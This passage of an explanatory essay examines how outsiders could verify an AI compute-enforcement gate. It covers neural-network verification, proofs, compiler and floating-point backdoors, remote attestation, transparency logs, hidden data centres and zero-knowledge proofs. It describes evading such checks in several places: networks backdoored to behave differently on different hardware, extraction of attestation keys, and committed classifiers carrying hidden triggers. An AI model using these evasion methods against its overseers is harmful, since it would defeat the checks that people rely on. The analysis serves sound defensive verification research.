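The gate's classifier needs different methods because its behaviour comes from learned weights, not program logic. A toy version shows how they work. Suppose the classifier has two neurons and looks only at x, the difference in memory use, in gigabytes, between a new job and the last job of a known run. One neuron outputs x when x is positive, the other outputs −x when x is negative, and each outputs 0 otherwise. The classifier adds the two outputs to get a score y, and assigns the job to the run if y is at most 1.5. The operator wants to prove that the classifier will assign a job to the run whenever its memory use is within one gigabyte of the last job's.

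Testing single values of x cannot prove this, but bound propagation calculates bounds on the output for the whole range of x at once. If x lies between −1 and 1, each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2. That bound is correct but too loose to prove the limit of 1.5, because the method does not account for the fact that the two neurons can never be active together.

Branch-and-bound recovers this fact by splitting the problem where a neuron switches on. If x is between 0 and 1, the second neuron outputs 0 and y is at most 1. If x is between −1 and 0, the first neuron outputs 0 and y is also at most 1. These cases cover every x in the range, so y is never more than 1. However, each additional neuron that might be on or off can double the number of cases.

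Practical tools therefore try to avoid splitting by carrying formulas forward instead of single numbers. When x is between −1 and 1, the first neuron never exceeds (x + 1)/2 and the second never exceeds (1 − x)/2. Adding these bounds cancels x and gives y ≤ 1 without any split. In a large network, the formulas are looser and the errors build up from layer to layer, so the tools split where it helps most and discard every branch whose bound is already good enough. Most of these proofs assume exact arithmetic, which a running network does not use.

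Researchers have compared such tools since 2020 in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition. One of its standard tests uses the ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft on how to avoid a collision. Each network has five inputs and 300 neurons, and the tools must prove how it rates its options in every situation within a given range, such as when the other aircraft is far away and slow. The 2022 competition also included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights. The tools had to determine whether small changes to a given picture could alter its label. The rules allowed at most six hours for each set of questions, which left minutes per question.

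Large language models have hundreds of billions of weights or more, thousands of times as many as VGG-16. They also feed each word they produce back in as input, so small uncertainties can spread through everything that follows. Tools will improve, so the 2022 figure is not a ceiling. A larger difficulty than size is that an enforcement system must give the right answer even when an adversary has changed the input a lot, whereas the image questions are about whether the answer stays the same when the input changes a little. In the toy example, a customer can waste an extra two gigabytes of memory, which makes y equal to 2, and the classifier treats the job as a new run. This is consistent with the theorem, which covers only differences of up to one gigabyte.

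ACAS Xu comes closer to what enforcement needs, because its properties cover whole ranges of situations. Distance, speed and angle are numbers, so engineers can write down what the network should do for each combination of them. Nobody has a comparable formula for "these two jobs are part of the same training run" or "this request is an attempt to evade the limit".

Ammann concedes that a direct proof about a neural controller, such as one that keeps a power grid stable, may be infeasible. One hope of her programme is to use neural certificates. The function V that bounded the gate's failure probability can itself be a neural network, found by training and then verified by a checker. Training does the hardest part of the search, but the checker still has to confirm the conditions on V in every state, and it needs a model of how the system moves from one state to the next.

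### Proving the gatekeeper instead

The more common plan is to leave the large model unproved and prove a small component that limits what the model can do. Dalrymple and colleagues' definition allows for this, since the guarantee applies to an AI agent together with the hardware and software around it. The component may be a gatekeeper or a shield. A shield can block a bad action or replace it with a safe one.

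An enforcement system needs a backup controller when refusing an action could cause harm. A data-centre gate can always fall back on refusing new jobs, but a grid controller that stopped acting might cause a blackout. In the design Ammann describes, a monitor watches the main controller, which can be any neural network, and can hand control to a simpler backup. One certificate covers all three together. The proof has to show that the monitor hands over control while the backup can still keep the system safe, which is harder than showing that the backup is safe once it has control.

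xv6 contains a working example of the whole idea. Users can run any program they like in a sandbox that blocks certain requests to the kernel. Kaashoek and Zeldovich proved, without knowing anything about the program, that it cannot corrupt the kernel, and that it can change files only if the user has already opened them for it. Their proof considers every instruction that any program could execute, and shows that each one either leaves the kernel's protections in place or hands control back to the kernel. But the sandboxed program may still write to the screen, so it can print a fake command prompt and fool the user. The sandbox limits what the program can do through the channels it closes, and leaves the content of the open ones unconstrained.

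Suppose the classifier gives every job a label k, and the gate keeps a separate total c_k for each label. The gate admits a job of r units without a permit only if c_k + r ≤ L. Then c_k never exceeds L for any label, whatever jobs arrive. The proof applies the earlier invariant argument to each label and assumes nothing about the classifier, so the bound holds even if the classifier assigns labels at random.

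That robustness is also a weakness, because if the classifier spreads one real training run over m labels, the run can receive up to m × L units. With L at 100 and five labels, the run can receive 500 units while every c_k stays within its limit. To get from the theorem about labels to the rule people care about, someone would have to prove that m is always 1.

No one is close to proving that the classifier correctly identifies jobs from the same training run, because whether two jobs belong to the same run does not depend only on their code. A customer can save a half-trained model, download it, and continue training it the next week from another account. A specification could define the second job as a continuation if its starting weights came from the first. But the gate receives only the weights, and the customer can disguise their origin by adding noise to them or training a new model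 to imitate the old one. The classifier therefore has to infer where the weights came from without a record of their history. The operator can measure how often it is right on known cases, as in the 90% figure behind the earlier probability bound, but this measurement is not a proof, and the rate may change when a customer tries a new trick.

The operator could remove the classifier from the argument by changing the rule. If the gate counted all jobs without a permit as a single run, no actual run among them could exceed L, and the proof would be complete for jobs in this data centre. But a hundred customers who each want 10 units would then have to share 100 units. Counting by account is less restrictive and just as easy to prove, but anyone could evade the limit by opening several accounts. Choosing between these drawbacks is a policy decision, and the proof can only show exactly what follows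 from that choice.

A gatekeeper also covers only what passes through it. Proving that an enforcement system will find and stop a run in another data centre would require a model of the world, and Dalrymple and colleagues require such a model to include every future effect that matters to the specification. It would have to cover customers who disguise their training runs, whose behaviour is not documented. Even for xv6, where the relevant world is a computer with published documentation, 77 tests exposed 35 differences between the researchers' model and three reference machines.

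### The objection from undecidability

Some critics hold that Rice's theorem makes the project impossible. According to the theorem, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. For any program P, one can write a gate that runs P and then admits a job over the limit. This gate breaks its rule if and only if P finishes. An algorithm that could judge every gate could therefore tell whether any program ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

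The theorem is correct, but the conclusion does not follow. The theorem is about methods that must give an answer for every program, whereas an operator has to prove only one program, which it can write with a proof in mind. If the operator submitted a gate that first ran a program P whose behavior was unknown, outsiders could reject it for lacking a proof, without having to determine whether it was safe. seL4 and CompCert were written with proofs in mind. xv6 suggests that ordinary software written for other purposes may also be provable with enough effort.

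The classifier is hard to verify because the number of possible inputs is astronomical and there is no formal statement to check the results against. Rice's theorem does not explain the difficulty. A network of fixed size always finishes on inputs of limited length, and a digital computer can represent only finitely many such inputs, so a machine could in principle try them all.

The objection has more force when an enforcement system must judge programs that other people write, as it would if the gate had to decide from a job's code whether the job would ever train a forbidden model. Customers, not the operator, would choose the programs, and some would choose ones that are hard to judge. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) give a modern version of the problem in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, where they prove that no system can have all three properties in the title.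 A system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, though it may answer "don't know"; it is trusted if people assume that it is accurate; and it reasons at human level if it can solve every case that a human can provably solve.

The proof builds a program G to defeat a verifier that checks whether programs always finish. G takes as input a program P and a record T of a verifier run. If T genuinely records the verifier concluding that P always finishes, G runs P on the pair (P, T) and returns something different from P's answer. Otherwise G stops at once. If the verifier is accurate, G runs only programs that finish, so G always finishes too, and anyone who trusts the verifier can prove this in a few lines. But suppose the verifier concluded that G always finishes, leaving a record T. Given the pair (G, T), G would have to return something different from its own answer on that pair, which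 is impossible. The verifier must therefore answer "don't know" about a program that its own users can prove harmless.

This rules out a perfect judge, but enforcement does not need one. G is contrived, and few customers will want to run it. Panigrahy and Sharan note that systems meeting looser definitions could avoid the result and still be useful. In practice, a gatekeeper can stay accurate by refusing whatever it cannot verify, though it will then turn down some harmless jobs. Proof-carrying code is an explicit version of this arrangement, in which whoever submits a program must supply the proof. AI agents make such proofs easier to write, but a start-up without an acceptable proof still could not run its job, even if the job were harmless.

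## How can an outsider know that the deployed system is the proven one?

A proof is about a text, such as a program's source code or a neural network's list of weights, but the data-centre gate is a machine in a building that outsiders cannot enter. A compiler translates the source code into a binary, the numeric instructions that the processor executes. The processor runs the classifier in rounded arithmetic, and the proof may not account for the rounding. The operator can replace the software at any time and may also own other machines without a gate.

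### From source code to binary

In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, explained how a compiler can plant a backdoor that appears in no source code. The compiler recognises the login program and adds a password that always works. Anyone reading the compiler's source would notice this, so the attacker also makes the compiler recognise its own source and insert both changes into the new compiler. The attacker compiles this version once and then restores the clean source. Every compiler built with the tampered one still inserts the backdoor, even though the source of both programs is clean.

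A compiler like this could recognise the gate's admission program and leave the test c + r ≤ L out of the compiled code for the operator's own account. The published source would still contain the test, and the proof about that source would still be valid.

A verified compiler such as CompCert removes part of this risk. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Xuejun Yang and colleagues generated random C programs, compiled each one with several compilers, including CompCert, and compared what the resulting binaries computed. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code for some valid program. CompCert's errors were in its unverified parts. Some were in the front end, which translated C source into the form where the proof began. Others were in the last stage, where CompCert produced instructions containing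 numbers too large for the space available because its model of the processor left out that limit. In about six years of processor time, the researchers found no wrong code produced by the verified stages in between.

Pedro Fonseca and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2017, when they reviewed and tested IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three distributed systems (programs that run across several machines) that had machine-checked proofs. They found 16 bugs, none in the protocols that the proofs covered.

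| Where the bug lay | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unproven code between the verified part and the disk or network | 11 | A crash while saving a snapshot lost data |
| Specification | 3 | The text did not ensure that each request runs exactly once |
| Verification tools | 2 | An incorrect program could appear to pass |

The gate has the same kind of border between proven and unproven code. After a restart, its proven program relies on unproven code to read the saved totals from disk. If that code treats a damaged file as empty, every run's c goes back to zero, and the theorem about c + r ≤ L does not protect against this.

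CompCert also leaves Thompson's attack possible, because it is written in Coq and an ordinary compiler without a proof turns the result into the program people run. A proof about the machine instructions, like the one for xv6, does not depend on a compiler. For systems without such a proof, outsiders have two checks that take less work.

A reproducible build produces the same binary, bit for bit, no matter who compiles the source. Most software doesn't build this way by default, because compilers and packaging tools record details such as the build time and folder name. Once developers have removed those differences, an outsider can compile the gate's source and compare a short fingerprint of the result with the operator's. Debian, a large free operating system, can rebuild more than 90% of its packages this way. The comparison detects whether the operator compiled altered source, but it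 doesn't detect Thompson's backdoor, because everyone who uses the same tampered compiler gets the same tampered binary.

David Wheeler's diverse double-compiling (2005) tests for that case. C(x) denotes the binary that compiler C produces from source x. Suppose the suspect compiler A has published source s and reproduces itself, so A(s) = A. The tester chooses an unrelated compiler T.

1. Compile s with T to get X = T(s). X will usually differ from A, because T generates instructions in its own way, but X should behave as s prescribes.
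2. Compile s with X. If A also behaves as s prescribes, then X(s) = A(s) = A, bit for bit.

A backdoor that copies itself through A breaks this equality unless T plants the same one. T can be slow or old, and can even contain other backdoors, as long as none of them affects this compilation. In 2023, the developers of Guix, another free operating system, went further by building their compilers up from a 357-byte program, short enough for a person to read.

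### The network in the proof and the network on the chip

Most proofs about neural networks assume exact arithmetic, but processors round, so a proof may not hold for a deployed classifier even though its weights need no compiler. Single precision, a common format, keeps 24 binary digits, so 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴. Computed from left to right, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is therefore 0 in single precision but 1 in double precision, which keeps more digits. The order of addition also matters, since 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 is 1 in both formats.

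Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that verifiers that neglect rounding can certify false claims. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, then used sums like the one above to build a neuron whose output depends on the precision of the machine it runs on, and used it to switch on a backdoor in a network that reads handwritten digits. One such network classified 98.11% of test images correctly in double precision and 0.11% in single precision. Each of the ten combinations of verifier and settings they tried missed a backdoor of this kind.

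Other versions respond to the order in which the machine adds numbers, which depends on the hardware, the software library and the workload. On one graphics processor, a network scored 0.11% when it handled images one at a time and 98.11% when it handled them in batches of ten. An operator could build this into the gate's classifier so that it detected split training runs during the public check but missed them in the data centre.

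This can happen even with a carefully built verifier. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) examines a certifier that other researchers had formally verified and that makes no rounding errors of its own. It certifies that no small change to an image will alter the network's answer. Murray added a million to the output of every neuron in one layer and subtracted the effect in the next. In exact arithmetic, these changes cancel, apart from a small effect on which neurons are active. On a real machine, adding numbers that large produces large rounding errors, which remain after the subtraction.

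The altered network was 98.33% accurate, down from 98.40%. The certifier approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images, and for 24 of them Murray found a nearby image that the running network classified differently. For a network that classifies colour photographs, the search refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9%. Both counts are minimums, because the search may have missed others.

Murray ran the same search on three ordinary, untampered networks and found no false certificates at the usual distances. Accidental rounding errors are therefore a small worry for networks like these. An enforcement system is a harder case because outsiders distrust the operator, who chooses the weights.

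Murray's own certifier adds a bound on how far rounding can move the network's outputs. It rejected every certificate he had refuted, and on most of the networks it rejected few valid ones. He proved the theory in Rocq, but the certifier itself is a separate Python program without a proof, which leaves the same gap between proof and program that CompCert was built to close. The certifier also assumes a particular rounding standard. Szász and colleagues expect any sound verifier to need strong assumptions of this sort, and recommend machines that always do the same operations in the same order. For the gate, the operator would have to publish the number format, library, hardware and batch size along with the weights, and outsiders would need a way to confirm that the machine uses them.

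### Remote attestation, step by step

Remote attestation is a signed statement by a hardware component about which software a distant machine has loaded. It usually works as follows.

1. **Measurement.** As the machine starts, each piece of software computes a fingerprint of the next piece before running it. The chip combines them into one value. If R is the value so far and h the new fingerprint, the next value is H(R, h), where H is a function for which nobody knows how to find two inputs with the same output. Changing any piece, or the order of the pieces, changes the final R.
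2. **Freshness.** The outsider sends a random number n. Without it, the operator could record an honest answer today and replay it after changing the software.
3. **Signature.** The chip signs R and n with a secret key that is supposed never to leave it. A certificate from the chip maker states that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip.
4. **Verification.** The outsider checks the signature, the certificate and n, makes sure that the maker has not revoked the key, and compares R with the expected value. A reproducible build lets outsiders compute that value themselves.
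5. **Binding.** The signed statement also contains a public key whose secret half only the measured software holds. Messages encrypted with it can be read only by that software.

If all five steps succeed, a genuine chip loaded the expected software. The software may still have flaws that let an attacker take it over later, or load things that nobody measured. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) describes an attack by the firm's researchers that swaps a model's weights as the software loads them. A measurement of the gate's program would miss this swap unless the weights were measured too.

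Enforcement requires every job to go through the proven gate, which ordinary attestation does not show. A person sending private data can withhold it until the machine has attested, and binding then ensures that only the attested software reads it. The start-up renting time in the data centre can likewise confirm that its own job went through the proven gate, but it is worried about its competitors' jobs, which it never sees. The operator could use one proven gate to answer every attestation request and send favoured customers' jobs through a different gate.

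To prevent jobs from bypassing the attested gate, the AI chips would have to run only jobs with a permission signed by that gate. Some proposals for international agreements include licences that a chip's built-in software enforces, but every chip in the building would need this mechanism, and outsiders would then have to trust it.

### Transparency logs and Private Cloud Compute

Attestation yields a fingerprint, which is useful only to someone who knows what software it belongs to. A transparency log is a public list of fingerprints. The operator can add entries but cannot remove any without detection. The log hashes its entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until a single value stands for the whole list. Anyone can confirm that an entry is included by recomputing the hashes from it to that value, which takes 20 hashes for a list of about a million entries. A similar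 calculation confirms that today's list extends yesterday's. The operator could still show different lists to different people, so outsiders have to compare the values they receive.

The best-known use of this in AI is Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which since 2024 has handled requests too demanding for the user's device. Willison (2024), a software developer, was most impressed by Apple's plan for letting outsiders verify that the data centre runs the software they audited. Apple promised to publish the software image of every version it runs and to record each one in a log. The user's device sends data only to machines that attest to running a listed version. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that let outsiders check the log's consistency, download each release and run it on a Mac.

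Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* also requires that no interface let Apple's own staff bypass the privacy protections, even during an outage. Another requirement, non-targetability, is meant to stop an attacker from singling out one user's data. An enforcement system would need both, since outsiders fear manual overrides and special treatment for chosen customers.

Apple publishes Private Cloud Compute's binaries for inspection but does not claim to have proved that they keep data private. The system therefore addresses the second link, that S is what runs, and leaves researchers to judge S by reading and testing it. Trail of Bits reported that when Apple announced the system, the cryptographer Matthew Green thought it was unclear how much of the machine-learning code Apple would release.

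Meta and Google announced similar systems in 2025. In June 2026 Apple extended its own to Google's data centres, with processors from Intel and NVIDIA and a security chip from Google. According to Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* (2026), hardware from at least two independent vendors must attest any component that could leak user data. Apple also keeps an append-only record of every machine, so that nobody can add an unlisted one unnoticed. MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026) reported that the system was not then fully implemented and that Apple planned to add the remaining protections during testing.

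### The chip maker and anyone who can reach the chip

In its original system, Apple designed the chips, wrote the software, ran the machines and kept the log. Outsiders could inspect the software, but they had to trust Apple that a valid signature came from a real chip that reported accurately. Any chip maker could certify a key for a chip that does not exist, and a program holding that key could attest to anything. Requiring two vendors means that both would have to fail or collude. But Apple, Intel, NVIDIA and Google are all American, so a foreign government might treat them as a single vendor.

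Someone who extracts a key from a genuine chip has the same power as a dishonest maker. In autumn 2025 three groups of researchers showed that a person with physical access to the machine can do this, or something close to it, cheaply. *Battering RAM* defeated protections in Intel and AMD server processors with equipment costing less than $50. *WireTap* extracted the attestation key from an Intel processor for less than $1,000. *TEE.fail*, at a similar price, extracted keys from newer Intel and AMD systems, including the Intel technology that Apple's extension now uses. It also showed how to fake the attestations that protect work on NVIDIA's AI chips. Intel and AMD replied that these products are not designed to resist attacks requiring physical access.

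That reply is reasonable for a bank that rents a server and worries about hackers or other customers, because the cloud company guards the building. The operator of an enforcement system owns the building and may have years to work on the machines, so the case the vendors exclude is the main one here. Attestation alone therefore gives a rival little assurance against a determined operator. Someone other than the operator has to monitor the hardware, with seals, cameras or resident inspectors.

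The compiler problem also arises in chip design. Hickey's chain from application to silicon, made by AI agents, uses Lean to check the first link, from the specification to the generated hardware description. Later links rely on automated tools that compare two circuits, because in August 2026 no public tool could import arbitrary hardware descriptions into Lean. Hickey reports that the chain's three checkers disagreed twice before the agents reconciled them. Claims about a design can also go out of date quickly. Hickey measured the share of Lean-checked flip-flops only for his first submission. He then revised the chip and has not repeated the measurement, so he gives no percentage for the version that went to the factory, which has 1,468 flip-flops.

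Even a full proof of a chip's design does not show that the factory built the chip as designed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists checking whether a scan of a finished chip matches the description of its design among its open research problems. It also calls for tamper-proof enclosures for servers, and chips with published security designs that many parties have examined.

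### After an update

Everything so far concerns one version of the software, but operators have to update it, if only to fix security holes. Apple's devices trust only software that Apple has cryptographically approved, so Apple can replace the software at any time, though the log prevents it from doing so secretly. This is a strong deterrent when the goal is to protect private data, but disclosure may come too late for enforcement, since outsiders would learn of a bad version of the gate when it was already blocking their jobs or letting a forbidden run through.

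Under a stricter rule, the program that installs updates would contain a proof checker and a fixed specification, and would reject any new version without a passing proof. AI agents could usually repair the xv6 proofs quickly after a change, so the delay before each update might be tolerable. A ban like Apple's on loading additional software at runtime would also be necessary, because otherwise the operator could change the gate between measurements.

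This rule cannot cover everything. The proof checker may contain a bug, as Lean's kernel did in July 2026, and an enforcement system that could never replace its checker would go on accepting false proofs. But anyone who can replace the checker can also install one that accepts anything. The same is true of the specification, and who may amend it is a political question as well as a technical one. Baker and colleagues suggest that where a verification tool can also enforce, several parties should have to approve each enforcement action. The same arrangement could protect updates, by requiring keys from, say, the operator, a regulator and a rival before the checker changes.

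Old versions are also a risk. Last year's release still has a valid signature and a log entry, but its unproven parts may have a known flaw. If an outsider accepts any logged version, the operator can go back to that release, so old fingerprints have to be removed from the list of acceptable ones. The chips' firmware also changes, on a schedule set by the chip maker.

### The machines nobody declared

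A proof about one system does not rule out that its operator runs others. The operator of a perfect gate could own a second data centre without one, or run a second enforcement tool under unpublished rules. The stag hunt in the first ARIA thesis had the same weakness.

Researchers have studied the problem mainly for treaties on AI development. They concentrate on computing power because it leaves physical traces. The United Nations science brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) explains that current techniques cannot reliably verify a model's inner workings to other parties, and calls computing power one of the most promising things to verify instead. Baker and colleagues write that inspectors must confirm both that declared uses of computing power are what the owner says they are and that there are no undeclared uses at known or hidden sites.

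At a known site, inspectors can do the second part by using sensor readings of the chips' power use to estimate how much computation they did, then subtracting the declared jobs. If the estimate is accurate to 5%, the work of 5,000 chips could go unnoticed in a data centre with 100,000. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) recommend keeping other power-hungry computing out of AI data centres because it would make these estimates less accurate. They also recommend keeping the centres away from military bases, where inspectors might see other secrets.

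Inspectors could rerun some of the declared jobs to confirm them. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes using devices to record the traffic between chips, then repeating the computation on two sets of machines, one supplied by the inspected side and one by the inspecting side. Each side trusts its own machines, and the results have to agree. A rerun may differ slightly from the original because of rounding, so inspectors must either control the order of operations exactly or tolerate small differences. A cryptographic proof that a given model produced a given output could in principle replace the rerun.

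These tools are at an early stage. Cankaya calls his paper a working draft and invites corrections. The engineering firm Amodo, which has a commercial interest in these tools, says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is building a pilot of traffic recording and recomputation on one rack of NVIDIA chips. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification: security features in the chips, traffic recorders, sensors, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They expect the three technical layers to remain open to evasion until research advances considerably. The other three could start sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work against a loyal and disciplined staff.

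Hidden sites are harder to check. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), written at the Existential Risk Observatory, an advocacy group, estimates what an outside observer could notice. It measures a site's size in H100-equivalents, a unit named after a widely used NVIDIA chip.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | What sets the building apart |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large cooling plant, unusual for a building of its size |
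| 1,000 | 1 MW | Little: hospitals and hotels have similar chillers |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Nothing: the whole facility fits in a 12-metre container |

The table assumes that nobody is hiding the site. The top row is based largely on one public experiment. A program examining satellite images found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that. Intelligence agencies may do better. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out deliberately concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

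Some proposed limits on AI training are low enough that a small data center could exceed them. Among four treaty proposals with a listed threshold, the strictest bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. If each H100 chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40% of its maximum, a thousand of them would reach that limit in 29 days, in a building that satellites probably could not pick out. The two most permissive proposals set the limit at 10²⁷, which 10,000 of these chips would take almost eight years to reach. A high limit is easier to enforce, but it allows more dangerous training.

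Inspectors can count chips where satellites don't help. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That number puts a rough ceiling on the size of the largest hidden cluster. New chips are easier to track, because one company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and only three companies make the special memory these processors need. If inspectors followed every new chip from the factory, they would have to search only for chips sold before the agreement began.

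The seabed looks like a less promising hiding place. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, considered an underwater cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents. Power and cooling would be manageable, and heat sensors would probably miss the site except in shallow, calm water, but repairs would be the main obstacle. When Meta trained a large model on 16,384 chips, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, and many faults in such clusters need someone to unplug a part or clean a cable. Laying the power cables would also require specialised ships, and only a few dozen exist. Teague and colleagues think that a government trying to hide a data centre would more likely put it underground or disguise it as a factory.

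These estimates all cover training large models. Running a finished model can take far fewer chips, so a secret enforcement tool that used a trained classifier could fit in the container at the bottom of the table. Research is also hard to detect. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the new techniques behind two leading models, which found that developers had worked out about half of those techniques with fewer than eight H100-equivalents. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret frontier project would eventually need more chips and become easier to notice.

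Scher lists 28 ways to verify limits on research and says some are not ready for use. For detecting covert projects, he ranks whistleblowers first, supported by secure channels and large rewards. His model is the US financial regulator's programme for informants, which has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests short-notice inspections that no country could refuse. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets its members demand such inspections of one another's facilities, but none has ever done so.

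## Can the check be public while the model or the rules stay secret?

The checks described so far require the operator to publish almost everything about the gate: its program, the classifier's weights and the settings of the machine that runs them. But a customer with a copy of the classifier could disguise the pieces of a split training run, test them against the copy, and submit them only once it classified every piece as a new run. The classifier also uses details of customers' jobs that the customers may want to keep from competitors. Yet if the operator publishes nothing, outsiders have to trust its claims about the gate.

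### What cheats learn from a published rule

People can obey a rule only if they know it, and a start-up can't dispute a blocked job without knowing the rule that blocked it. A secret rule may also target individuals. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a tax-audit formula that adds weight for one combination of postal code, gender and birth month, which could be enough to single out one person.

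On the other side, good evidence shows that people game published thresholds. Colombia gave households a poverty score and reserved some welfare benefits for those below a cut-off. Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover's *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (2011) found that scores began to bunch just below the cut-off at about the time local officials received the scoring formula. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of powerful chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Within weeks NVIDIA was offering Chinese customers a version of its A100 chip that exchanged data at 400. These sales were legal until the United States rewrote the rule a year later.

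For the gate, it matters which part the operator publishes. If customers know L, some will stop at 99 units, which complies with the limit. If 99 units is dangerous, L is too high. The classifier is different because it relies on indirect signs, such as similar memory use, that a customer can change without changing what the job does. Kroll and colleagues note that people are more likely to game a measure when it is easy to alter and only loosely tied to what the authority wants to know. This favours publishing L and the specification while keeping the classifier's weights secret. Customers will still slowly learn how the classifier behaves, since they can submit test jobs and see which ones the gate links.

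Random inspection works even when everyone knows the rule. Suppose the operator inspects one randomly chosen job in twenty by hand. A run split into five jobs has a 23% chance of at least one inspection, and a run split into a hundred has a 99% chance, so splitting a run more finely is riskier. But an operator that draws the random numbers itself can redraw until the jobs of people it favors are not selected. Kroll and colleagues suggest computing every choice from one recorded starting number, which could come from a public dice roll or from several parties who distrust each other. Anyone with that number can then repeat the draw.

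### Why publishing source code is not the answer

Kroll and colleagues, a group of computer scientists and legal scholars, argue that publishing source code is often neither sufficient nor necessary to make software accountable. Lawyers had often proposed publication as the remedy.

Publishing the source code is insufficient partly because code is hard to read, even for experts. One annual contest asks programmers to hide malicious behaviour in code that looks innocent, and backdoors have survived for years in security products that specialists had reviewed. With machine learning, the source code shows how the system learned its rule but not the rule itself. Even a person who has read and understood a published rule can't tell whether the authority used it in their case.

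It is often unnecessary because much of what people want to know does not depend on seeing the code. Kroll and colleagues call this procedural regularity, and it has four parts:

- The authority applied the same rule in every case.
- It fixed and recorded the rule before it knew whom the rule would affect.
- Anyone with the rule and the inputs can reproduce each decision.
- No interested party controlled the random choices.

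Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that an unjust rule can pass all four tests. They claim that an authority can use commitments and zero-knowledge proofs to prove procedural regularity while keeping the rule secret.

### Committing to the classifier

A commitment works like a sealed envelope that everyone can see and nobody can open without a key. To commit to the weights W, the operator picks a long random key k and publishes

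C_W = H(W, k)

where H is a hash function like the one that produces fingerprints in remote attestation. Different weights would give a different fingerprint, so the operator can't later claim that the envelope held them. The key stops outsiders from testing guesses. If the operator committed to a yes-or-no verdict without a key, anyone could hash both answers and see which one matched.

If a dispute reaches court, a judge can order the operator to hand over W and the key k, and confirm that they produce the commitment C_W. But the operator may refuse or claim to have lost the key, and revealing W ends its secrecy. A zero-knowledge proof lets the operator prove a fact about W without revealing W.

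### Proving one verdict

For each job, the procedure would be as follows.

1. Before any jobs arrive, the operator publishes C_W and the classifier's architecture F, which is the sequence of calculations without the weights.
2. When a job arrives, the gate's meters produce a record x of its behaviour and of the runs it might belong to. The operator publishes a commitment C_x to that record.
3. The classifier computes its verdict, y = F(W, x).
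4. The operator publishes y with a proof that it knows some W and x that match the two commitments and satisfy y = F(W, x).
5. Anyone can check the proof using F, C_W, C_x and y, without seeing W or x.

The proof system must have three properties, which *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) defines for the related task of auditing a secret model. Completeness means that an honest operator can always produce a proof that passes. Soundness means that a dishonest operator has only a negligible chance of passing with a false claim. Zero knowledge means that the checker learns nothing beyond whether the claim is true.

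Many of these systems use a method called sumcheck, which lets a checker confirm a huge sum without adding it up. Suppose one neuron adds four products of weights and inputs, equal to 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the operator claims the total is 10. The products are the values of g(a, b) = 1 + 2a + b when a and b are each 0 or 1.

1. The operator sends the line s(a) = 3 + 4a, which should equal g(a, 0) + g(a, 1). The checker confirms that s(0) + s(1) = 3 + 7 = 10.
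2. The checker picks a random value for a, say 5. Since s(5) = 23, g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) should be 23. The operator sends t(b) = 11 + b, which should equal g(5, b), and the checker confirms that t(0) + t(1) = 11 + 12 = 23.
3. The checker picks a random value for b, say 7, and computes t(7) = 18. The operator uses its commitments to prove that g(5, 7) really is 18.

To claim a total of 11, the operator would have had to send a different line in the first step. Two different lines meet in at most one point, and the checker chooses from billions of values or more, so the false line would almost certainly give a wrong value at the chosen point. The operator would then have to defend another false sum in the second step, and the third step would expose the false claim. A sum of 2ⁿ terms needs n rounds, so a billion terms take about 30.

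When a proof is published, no checker is there to make random choices, so the operator derives them from a hash of everything it has sent so far. The lines reveal a little about the products. Zero-knowledge versions hide this by mixing a random polynomial into g, so that the messages look random but the checks still work. For steps that are not simple arithmetic, the operator proves that each input-output pair appears in a public table.

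### What the proof of a verdict leaves open

An accepted proof shows that the committed classifier, applied to the committed record, gives the published verdict. If every verdict refers to the same commitment C_W, the operator can't use a lenient classifier for its friends or show inspectors a better one than it uses on customers.

The proof does not show that the record is genuine. An operator could invent a harmless record for a favoured customer's job and prove a correct verdict about it. Customers can check their own records against their own measurements if the operator opens those commitments to them, but they can't check a competitor's. The proof also doesn't show that the gate acted on the verdict, or that every job went through the gate. Evidence for those facts has to come from the attested hardware and inspections already described.

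The proof also does not show that the classifier works well. The committed weights could contain a backdoor that clears any job carrying a secret marker, and because the proof is zero-knowledge, outsiders could not inspect the weights to find it.

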